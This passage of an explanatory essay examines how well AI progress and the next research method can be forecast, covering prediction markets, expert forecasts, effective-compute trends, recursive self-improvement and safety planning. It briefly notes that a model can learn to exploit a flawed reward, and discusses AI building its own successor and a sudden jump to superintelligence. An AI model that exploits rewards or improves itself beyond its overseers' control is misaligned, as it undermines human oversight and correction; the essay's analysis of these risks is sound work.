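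Francesca Rossi, who led the panel, agrees with the majority on scaling. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Brodsky quotes her as saying that models solve olympiad problems but still fail at simple arithmetic. Rossi works at IBM, which is exploring systems in which a symbolic program checks a language model's answers, so she has a stake in one of the remedies. The panel listed long-term planning, continual learning and lasting memory of events among the missing abilities, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Like Hassabis's list, this one includes no method for achieving them.

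### A bet on the transformer

The computer scientist Jonathan Frankle has bet fellow computer scientist Sasha Rush that on 1 January 2027, a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most benchmarks in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text.

Other people have since put odds on the outcome. Traders on Manifold bet play money on the question *Is attention all you need?* On the forecasting site Metaculus, users will_aldred and elifland asked nearly the same thing in *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...* (2024).

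| Site | Date | Chance that transformers still lead | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | By September 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 98% | 19 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |

A probability of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, while 56% means odds of about 1.3 to 1. Two groups considering almost the same question a few months apart should not differ that much. Fewer than 20 people produced the Metaculus figure. Manifold traders have to tie up their play money until 2027, which may keep the price below the probability they believe is right.

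The wording probably explains part of the gap, because "transformer-like" has no agreed meaning. Traders on Manifold asked whether mixture of experts counts, and one reported that Rush said it does if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid. Hybrids are hard to classify because they mix attention with other kinds of layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models, for example, have only a few attention layers among many Mamba-2 layers, so whether they count depends on whether a judge requires some attention or mostly attention. A very generous judge could even accept a model that uses only linear attention, although it is also a recurrent network.

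Other questions set clearer rules. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves "no" only if the leading architecture differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and close calls count as transformers. Under that rule, a hybrid would probably still count as a transformer. The question stood at 97% in December 2025. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* lists the components a model must have, but its author alone decides which model is the most capable. It stood at 63% with only ten traders.

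A judge of the original bet may also not know what the leading models contain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their designs. With less than three months left, Frankle looks likely to win, since the strong models whose designs are public still use some attention.

His win would show that he was right to expect stability. But the bet covers only architecture, so someone could have predicted its outcome correctly and still missed reasoning models, the most important new method of these years. One Manifold trader sold a "no" position because they expected researchers to put their effort into reinforcement learning instead of new architectures.

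Bets like this are also a slow way to find out who has foresight. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability they gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that a new architecture takes over once in ten years, and that forecasters give a probability for it every January. One who always says 10% scores 0.01 in each of the nine quiet years and 0.81 in the year of the change, an average of 0.09. One who always says 0% averages 0.10. Neither has any idea when the change will come, and their scores are nearly the same.

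A forecaster who said 50% in the right year and 5% in the others would have an average score of about 0.03. That is much better, but nearly all of the improvement comes from one year. Leading language models have changed their basic architecture once since 2012, which is too few times to tell whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky.

### Predictions by individuals

At a conference in December 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without labels, was the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He based the comparison on how much information each kind of training signal provides. A reward provides a few bits now and then, a label provides somewhat more, and predicting the missing parts of a video provides millions of bits per example.

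LeCun's view was unfashionable at the time, because AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in March 2016 with the help of reinforcement learning. It also matched how companies built language models for years afterwards, with a huge amount of pre-training, some imitation of good answers, and a little reinforcement learning. But LeCun did not name the transformer, which did not exist yet, and he expected systems to learn mainly by predicting video. The proportions have also changed since then. Toby Ord thought that xAI had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training.

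Ilya Sutskever's 2019 plan, as Jerry Tworek remembers it, put pre-training and reinforcement learning in the right order. Even so, people who worked on the plan daily could not tell when it would succeed. Tworek and his colleagues acted on it early. In the interview that 许 published, he says that when GPT-3 began training, his first thought was how to apply reinforcement learning to it, and that the first version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, came out of such experiments.

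Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. He suggested that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns, and he recommended combining it with symbolic methods. GPT-4 came out a year later and was a large improvement, so the title was wrong about the near future. His complaint that the models were unreliable was more accurate, and today's models do use symbolic programs as tools. He didn't specify in the essay how long the slowdown would last or how to measure it, so he and his critics can still argue about it.

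Marcus opened that essay with a failed prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer on the other side of the debate. In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The deadline made his prediction possible to check, and hospitals still needed radiologists when the five years were up.

Tworek has withdrawn his forecast that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI, although he still considers it necessary. He changed his mind before anyone could test the forecast, and he now leads a company whose plans depend on the new view.

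| Forecast | What it specified | What it left open | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2016 | Relative importance of three kinds of learning | Date, architecture | Mostly right until about 2024, less so since |
| Sutskever, 2019 | Two training stages and their order | Date, architecture, source of the rewards | Right about reasoning models, unproven for AGI |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning close to its limits | Date, measure of progress | Wrong in the near term |
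| Tworek, before his revision | Reinforcement learning leads to AGI | Date | He withdrew it |

The two successful forecasts were about the general direction of training, and they may be partly due to selection effects. Suppose 200 researchers each pick one of 20 research directions at random. About ten will pick the right one, and interviewers will later ask those ten how they predicted it.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman as betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, but he gave no date, so the forecast can't be proven wrong.

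Reporters can also make a forecast sound more precise than it was. In the interview, Tworek roughly estimates that human researchers will remain important to AI research for at least two more years. The headline says they have two years left. If they are still important in three years, Tworek's estimate will have been right and the headline wrong.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Controlled studies avoid selective memory because the researchers fix the questions in advance and count every answer. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether people or language models can tell which of two research ideas will work better. The forecaster reads a description of each idea, with the results removed, and picks one. A question might compare two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules.

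Both ideas in each pair came from the same published paper, which compared them on at least three benchmarks. The right answer was the idea that won on more of them. The test contained 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended.

The group built its own forecasting system. A search program looked for related papers from before June 2024 and summarised them. GPT-4.1, which the group had trained further on 6,000 older pairs, then chose between the two ideas. For comparison, 25 NLP researchers judged 45 of the pairs, with five specialists on each topic.

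| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 in NLP | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | The same 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained system | The same 45 | 64.4% |
| GPT-4.1 without the extra training | All 1,585 | About 52% |
| Trained system | All 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Trained system | 33 with an unpublished idea | 63.6% |

The experts did no better than chance. Their individual answers matched the majority 75% of the time, but this overstates how much they agreed. Five people answering by coin toss would match the majority 69% of the time, because each person's answer counts toward it. The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair, so they might do better with a week to think and a few small experiments.

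The system judged 29 of 45 pairs correctly and the experts 22, a difference of only seven pairs, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 14 or 15 percentage points. The result for unpublished ideas is weaker still. The system got 21 of 33 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. Its 77% accuracy on the full test is much more reliable.

The scoring makes the language models look worse than they were. Each model answered twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and Wen and colleagues counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. The experts answered only once. A model that guessed separately each time would be right on only 25% of pairs, so the untrained model's 52% is better than guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better.

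The group tested whether the trained system relied on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not reduce its accuracy. They also used a language model to suggest possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. Across 289 of these, accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% on pairs where it gave the wrong one, so the system had some biases, but the shortcuts did not fully explain its accuracy. The system makes useful guesses but does not give usable reasons for them, and training it to write out its reasoning before answering reduced its accuracy to 48%.

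Choosing between two ideas is much easier than finding the best of several hundred. OpenAI's Mark Chen, for example, had to rank 300 internal projects. If one of them were the next big method, and a forecaster correctly preferred it to each rival 77% of the time, the forecaster would still rank about 69 other projects above it. The method would come around 70th, so a company that could scale up only five projects would miss it.

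A very large improvement might be easier to spot than a typical one, or harder if it looks strange. The test can't show which, because it treats a tiny difference between two ideas the same as a huge one. Nearly all its pairs compare modest ideas at scales the researchers had enough compute to test, so an idea that only works better with far more compute would be counted as the worse of its pair.

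*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to results from public leaderboards. Small, specially trained models matched or beat the leading general models at comparing ideas, so such forecasts take little compute. But the test covered only NLP, and its labels may contain errors from the leaderboards. Nobody has yet shown that using the forecasts leads a research group to better ideas.

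### Judging ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well reviewers can judge research ideas before seeing results. In the study, 43 researchers carried out 43 ideas, of which human experts had written 19 and a program based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers received their ideas at random within topics they had chosen, and spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand from 1 to 10, and 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where each idea came from.

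| Ideas and measure | Average before | Average after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores before and after testing rose and fell together exactly, and 0 would mean no linear relation. On this evidence, reviewers could hardly tell which ideas would turn out well. They predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly but could not pick out the effective ones. The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before testing, but their scores fell much more afterwards. The AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be rated slightly less exciting than the other AI ideas after testing, with a correlation of −0.32.

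The samples are small, so the true correlations could be much higher. For the effectiveness of AI ideas, a correlation of about 0.5 would fit the data. Reviewers also differ in taste, which would weaken the correlation even if they all predicted the results perfectly. One reviewer wrote of an idea, "This is pretty hard to predict", and others assumed that the experiments would succeed. When reviewers saw real results, they noticed weak baselines, poor metrics and high computing requirements that they had overlooked in the proposals.

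Changes to the plans explain little of the gap. The researchers could adjust details but not the central method, and they made about three changes per project. One AI idea required a dataset that did not exist. For six others, the researchers replaced the proposed human judges with automatic scoring, but excluding those six did not change the main result.

All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, chosen so that one person could test them within three months. Their average overall score was about 4 or lower, and a 4 on the reviewers' scale means rejection by a major conference. The study gives good reason to distrust confident judgements of untested ideas, but it probably contained no breakthrough for anyone to foresee.

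### Predicting which topics will meet

The highest accuracy in this field comes from a different task, predicting which concepts researchers will study together. Mario Krenn and colleagues built a network of concepts from AI research, linking two concepts if a paper had studied them together. Teams in a 2021 competition received the network from an earlier year and predicted which unconnected concepts researchers would link later. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) reported the results, and a journal version followed in 2023.

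The best methods had an AUC above 99% for strong links, which appear at least three times. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that became linked above a randomly chosen pair that did not. The best entries combined machine learning with hand-designed measures.

When an event is rare, a method with an AUC of 99% can still produce mostly false positives. Suppose 100 of a million unconnected pairs will become strongly linked. The method might catch 95 of the 100 while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, or about 50,000 pairs. Only about one in 500 flagged pairs would become strongly linked.

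A link between two topics is also a poor sign that combining them works. It means that researchers worked on them together, perhaps because both are popular, and the papers may report that the combination failed. *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs* (2024) is more useful for forecasting methods because it predicts which new combinations will have high impact. A neural network trained on 2016 data with 141 features reached an AUC of 0.948 on 2019 data. But a widely cited combination may not perform well, and it may never enter a leading system.

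A new method can also begin as a concept that the network doesn't contain. In 2016 a program could have ranked new combinations of attention with hundreds of other topics, but not with the transformer, because nobody had yet written a paper about it.

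## Can AI progress be forecast without naming the next method?

Nobody has shown much skill at predicting which method will succeed next, so some forecasters don't name one. They extrapolate a total that every method contributes to, estimate how long the next big invention will take, whatever it turns out to be, or expect AI systems to find the next method.

### Extending a total

The usual total is effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply the yearly growth in compute per dollar, in spending on hardware and in the efficiency of methods:

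1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 a year to be cautious, which means effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. No particular method appears in the calculation. The factor of 3 is an average over the methods researchers invented in the past, and the forecast assumes that future inventions will contribute as much.

That factor is also the most disputed of the three. The table shows four values for it and keeps the other two rates fixed. Genewein's group uses 3, and Epoch AI researchers have estimated 6 and 10. The lowest value is a rate for small models, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes from experiments by Gundlach's group.

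| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly growth of effective compute | Growth over five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.6 | 5,600 times | 4.0 years |
| 3 | 11.25 | 180,000 times | 2.9 years |
| 6 | 22.5 | 5.8 million times | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 37.5 | 74 million times | 1.9 years |

The five-year totals differ by a factor of about 13,000, but the dates in the last column differ by only about two years. So a forecaster can say roughly when a given amount of effective compute will arrive, even with a poor estimate of how much there will be in 2031.

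Predicting ability from effective compute is harder. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, then tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues allow for either outcome or anything in between, and warn that the margins of error grow so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

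Forecasts of AI progress are more reliable when they predict the price of what AI can already do. Hardware and methods together should cut the compute cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, even if spending stops growing. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This forecast still relies on better methods, but only to make existing abilities cheaper, not to supply what today's systems lack.

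### What happened to the trend in 2024

Forecasters can avoid the conversion problem by directly extrapolating a measure of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines current models' scores from many tests into one scale, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes this as a 90% acceleration that roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

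Someone who extended the old trend line from April 2024 would have predicted a rise of 16 points over the next two years, while the new rate gives about 30. That 14-point error is large, since Claude Opus 4.8 scores only 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025.

The index also gives a rough check on the tenfold estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses a slope of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, so ten times the compute is worth

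6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points

If effective compute had grown tenfold every year, the index should have risen by about 15 points a year. It rose that fast only after April 2024. Before then it rose 8 points a year, which corresponds to effective compute growing about 3.4-fold a year. The estimate of 15 points per tenfold increase is uncertain because developers tended to add compute and better methods at the same time.

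The timing does not perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. A second measure, the time horizon estimated by the AI testing organisation METR, sped up by 40% in October. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues warn that their detection method looks for a single breakpoint, while real accelerations may be more gradual. The slow early rate is also uncertain, since Epoch AI urges caution about index values from before 2023.

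Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the index, METR's time horizons and a collection of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted these measures best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

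The best curve required knowing how each model had been trained, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to forecast without naming methods. Nobody could have drawn the second line at the start of 2024. The three measures are also less independent than they look, because they are all weighted towards tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning improves performance on these tasks most easily, so progress on work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

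A forecaster now has to choose which period's growth rate to extend. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates from METR's revised data that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Suppose models can handle 10-hour tasks. After two years at METR's older rate of 3.3-fold a year, they could handle tasks of about 110 hours, or nearly three working weeks. At tenfold a year, they could handle tasks of 1,000 hours, about half a working year.

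The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute, which is the same limit Toby Ord pointed to. The prediction is hard to check so far, because the best models have reached time horizons of about 17 hours and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable, as the website Globaia notes. But it shows how much a good extrapolation depends on knowing why growth is fast, and here the reason is a particular method.

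### How long until the next paradigm?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers people who say that language models can never become AGI and that AGI, because it needs a new paradigm, is too far off to worry about. He grants the need for a new paradigm, meaning a discovery as important as the transformer or deep learning, and asks how long that discovery should take.

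His answer relies on Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait nine more years for something as revolutionary, and he gives a 25% chance that it comes within three.

These figures follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the interval between two paradigms. Let t be the years since the last one and W the unknown years until the next. The share of the interval that has already passed is t/(t + W), and if the moment is random, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait W is longer than some number of years s exactly when the share is below t/(t + s). Therefore

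P(W > s) = t/(t + s)

With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than nine years is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an arrival within three years is 25%. The chance of waiting more than 81 years is 9/90, or 10%. The distribution's tail is so heavy that the average wait is infinite. Alexander mentions the heavy tail but does not give the 81-year figure.

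The result depends strongly on which discovery counts as the last paradigm. His list of landmarks includes deep learning in 2010, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and reasoning with test-time compute in 2024.

| Last paradigm | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 10% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
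| Training on human ratings | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 36 years |
| Reasoning models | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 18 years |

If reasoning models count as a paradigm, the chance of another within three years is 60% instead of 25%. Which row applies depends on what current AI is missing. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of current AI, such as continual learning and unlimited context, from true paradigm shifts, such as completely new architectures or ways of training. They think AGI will need some of the evolutions, which many researchers are already working on. The bottom rows fit that view. Rows nearer the top fit the view of LeCun and others who want a different foundation, and Genewein's group considers shifts of that size "near impossible" to predict.

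The rule also wastes information, because it uses only the time since the last discovery and ignores how often such discoveries have come. Suppose that they arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the forecaster starts with no idea whether the rate is high or low. If n discoveries came in the past t years, a standard calculation gives

P(W > s) = (t/(t + s))ⁿ

With n = 1, this is Alexander's formula. His list has three landmarks in the sixteen years since deep learning, so n = 3 and t = 16. The median wait is then about four years, and there is a 10% chance of waiting more than about 18 years, instead of 81. But this counts training on human ratings as equal to the transformer, and few people who want a new foundation would accept that.

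One discovery may not be enough. Hassabis has spoken of "one or two" big breakthroughs. Under the same assumptions, with the transformer as the only past case, the chance of at least two within s years is (s/(9 + s))², which is about 6% for three years and 25% for nine.

Alexander expects progress to be faster than his rule predicts. He says new discoveries may get harder, but the number of researchers usually grows enough to make up for it, and in AI it has grown extraordinarily fast. He also thinks a new paradigm would produce results quickly, because the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were mostly spent building up computing power that companies now have. This is plausible for a method that suits existing chips, but the delay could be long for one that doesn't. Diffusion models took six years to overtake GANs, and lack of computing power was not the only reason.

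His calculation does succeed against the view it targets. Someone who is sure that AGI needs an invention as big as the transformer, and knows nothing else, can't rule out AGI within five years, but can't rule out a wait of several decades either.

### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

Alexander argues that the best way to forecast AI progress is to extrapolate from language models, even if they stop short of AGI. He thinks companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works. When it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try existing proposals. He predicts that one of these will work and that progress will resume where it left off, "going at the same rate".

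Reasoning models, the most recent change of method, do not fit this description. They arrived while larger pre-training runs were still producing the expected gains, and progress was faster afterwards. This still supports his broader point that needing new methods would not necessarily delay AGI. But if one new method can double the pace, another could presumably change it much less.

The switch to the next method should not lower the best available score, because companies can keep selling their old models until something beats them. But that doesn't limit how long the score might stay flat first. If the index rises by 15 points a year and then stalls, a forecast that extends the earlier trend will be 5 points too high after four months and 60 points too high after four years.

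Alexander's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. His waiting-time rule gives about a 4% chance that a paradigm as big as the transformer will arrive in any given four-month period in the near future. His second argument implies that a few months should be enough once companies need one. He could reply that the past nine years were slow because nobody had to look very hard. But then those years are a poor guide to how long a determined search would take, and the waiting-time figures lose their basis.

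### Leaving the search to AI

If companies have to search for a missing method, AI may help them find it. In 2026, Sam Altman bet that there is "another new architecture to find" and said he would use AI to help look for it. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, called Altman's bet a major retreat, because Altman had claimed fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

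The words Marcus quotes are weaker than his headline. Altman said that a better architecture exists, not that AGI requires one. He probably made the remark on 14 February 2026 at TreeHacks, a student programming event at Stanford. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told the audience there that second-year students would graduate into a world with AGI. In another Stanford talk, described in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided". He seems to think that scaling is working and that a scaled model can help find something better.

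If he is right, a forecaster can ask how good AI systems are at research instead of which method comes next. These systems are already useful for narrow improvements. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* reports that AlphaEvolve found a 23% speed-up inside Gemini's architecture, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

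The gap between 23% and 1% implies that the improved part took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it infinitely fast, training would have become only about 5% shorter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight economists and AI researchers, predicts "growth spurts" for this reason. AI quickly improves the parts of the work it is good at, and then the other parts limit the speed of progress. The paper also predicts that AI will help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a program faster, and less where they take many, as in finding the new architecture Altman hopes for.

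The paper collects other evidence that points both ways:

- Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.
- AI systems generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.
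- METR paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first gains cheaply, but stopped improving after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed and did not run out of ideas so quickly.

The NanoGPT curve for agents comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Jerry Tworek, whose company depends on automated research, describes the same pattern. In the interview that 许 published, he says that agents carry out clear instructions very well but that their own ideas are usually poor. He thinks no model understands the subject as deeply as a person who has spent ten years on it.

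### Is the feedback strong enough?

Better AI could speed up research, which would produce better AI, and so on. Cunningham's group asks when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or compute. Their condition is

r × e × c > 1

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency from better methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
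- e is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point more on the Epoch index.
- c is the number of index points gained per unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency, about 6.5.

The loop therefore sustains itself if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate e, the group used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was unclear. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point.

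At 9%, a one-point improvement produces about 0.56 of a further point through better research, which produces another 0.32, then 0.18, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. At 15%, each point would produce another full point, so the total would grow without limit.

The estimate of 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overstate how much a tool helps them and because engineering is only part of research. The threshold is uncertain too. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. But with physical compute also growing fourfold a year, the index should then have risen by about 24 points a year, and it rose by 15. Lowering c to match the index brings the threshold back up to about 12%.

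So the loop was probably not self-sustaining over this period as a whole, though the group believes e is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic was much bolder in May 2026, giving a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

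Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by another route and adds what happens as a paradigm runs out. His version compares two quantities:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and ends up in the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The loop amplifies itself when R = aχ/σ is above 1. If a is 0.20, half the gain survives and σ is 0.15, then R is 0.67 and small improvements fade out. If better testing let 90% of the gain survive, R would be 1.2.

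In this model, more compute or staff speeds up progress but does not change R, so fast progress does not prove that the loop is self-amplifying. Burtsev also assumes that research gets much harder near the limits of a paradigm. In his reference case, σ is five times as large at 80% of the way to the limit as it is at the start, so a self-amplifying loop can stop amplifying. A new architecture could move the limit further away, but if the search is left to AI, the loop could stop amplifying before AI finds one. The model contains no evidence about where the real limit is.

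### Ideas still need compute

The strongest practical objection is that small experiments can rank methods wrongly, so somebody still has to test the candidates at scale. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. Suppose again that small tests narrow 300 ideas to 30 and a company has enough compute to scale up five. If agents produce 3,000 ideas of the same quality, the same tests leave 300, but the company can still scale up only five, so its expected number of successes doesn't change. To raise that number, agents would have to produce better ideas or predict more accurately which ones will work at scale.

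Waiting for results also limits the loop. In Burtsev's model, once research is very fast, an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and models are six months apart, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year, however many agents are working.

More capable AI systems could also ease the shortage of compute for experiments. They might choose experiments better and so need fewer, and revenue from selling them can pay for more chips. Economists have tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for the shortage, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes the findings as inconclusive.

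The same paper suggests that past methods may have needed large amounts of compute because the companies that looked for them expected to have it. Those companies had little reason to search for methods that work best in small training runs. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute would have a strong incentive to look for such methods and could test them without much compute, though nobody knows how many exist.

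## What does uncertainty about the next method mean for AI safety work and regulation?

Safety researchers have to decide which kind of AI to prepare for before anyone knows which method will produce AGI. Most of them study language models. If AGI comes from something else, some of their work will be wasted, and laws written with language models in mind may not cover the most dangerous systems.

### The case for preparing for current methods

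In "Prosaic AI Alignment" (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that "prosaic" AGI should be the largest focus of alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Prosaic AGI is AGI that companies build without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. Christiano recommended this focus even though he put the chance of such AGI at only "more than 10%".

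One reason to work on aligning AI built with familiar methods was that the work could start at once. Researchers already knew how they might train a powerful agent to maximise something easy to calculate, such as profit, but not how to train it to respect human wishes, and having a finished AGI would not solve that problem. Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI came within 15 years, and AI that came so soon would probably use familiar methods.

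He also put a limit on how much productivity researchers could lose by guessing wrong. Suppose alignment work is useless unless it fits the right architecture, and researchers work only on the most likely one, which has probability p. Knowing the right architecture in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as productive, which is a factor of two if p is 50% and 20 if p is 5%. So the argument is much less reassuring if most of the probability belongs to designs that nobody has described.

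Christiano published the essay about seven months before the transformer appeared. In 2017, he and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using people's comparisons of their behaviour, and OpenAI later used the same idea to turn GPT-3, a transformer, into InstructGPT. At least one alignment method has therefore carried over to a new architecture. It did not solve the problem he described, though, because a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward.

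Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also assumes that the current paradigm will remain dominant for the foreseeable future. It says powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and so favours safety measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training process.

They consider two ways the assumption could fail. If progress stalled, much of their research would matter less, but the danger would also be smaller. If a new paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. They think this is unlikely because companies have invested so much money and expertise in current methods, have little reason to look elsewhere while those methods work, and have no alternative that is close to competitive. They concede that rising training costs could push companies towards cheaper methods.

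However, their definition of the paradigm is very broad. It covers systems that use large amounts of compute and data through learning and search, helped by better algorithms. It excludes, for example, systems that hardly learn at all and digital copies of human brains. LeCun's world models and Sutton's continual learners would presumably fall within the current paradigm. This breadth makes the assumption likely to hold, but particular safety tools could stop working even if it does.

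The plan depends more heavily on another assumption, that progress will be continuous. Shah and colleagues expect no large jumps in general ability as long as compute and research effort grow gradually, though progress could still be very fast in calendar time. If they are right, researchers can test their methods on each generation of models, correct mistakes before the next, and plan only a few generations ahead.

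The sudden improvement that came with reasoning models was a mild test of the assumption that AI progress is continuous. It was far smaller than the jump that Shah's group describes as a failure of that assumption, a single step from chatbots to a system that makes all human work obsolete. But it shows that a new method can cause a jump in capabilities without a matching jump in compute.

### A method that arrives with little warning

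Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts a much larger jump. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field, to come from a "brain-like" method that nobody has yet discovered. His argument has five steps:

1. The human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm repeated many times, and its design has to fit in a small genome. Yet people use it for farming, science and rocketry, which evolution never prepared them for. So a fairly simple and very general learning algorithm exists.
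2. Language models lack this algorithm, and no amount of scaling or extra training will supply it.
3. The new method will need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming processor could train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the compute that companies used for language models in 2022.
4. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text. A brain-like system has to work its way up from nothing, so by the time it can do anything that language models can't, its designers will have solved nearly all the hard problems. Getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research.
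5. The world will therefore have somewhere between no warning and two years of it.

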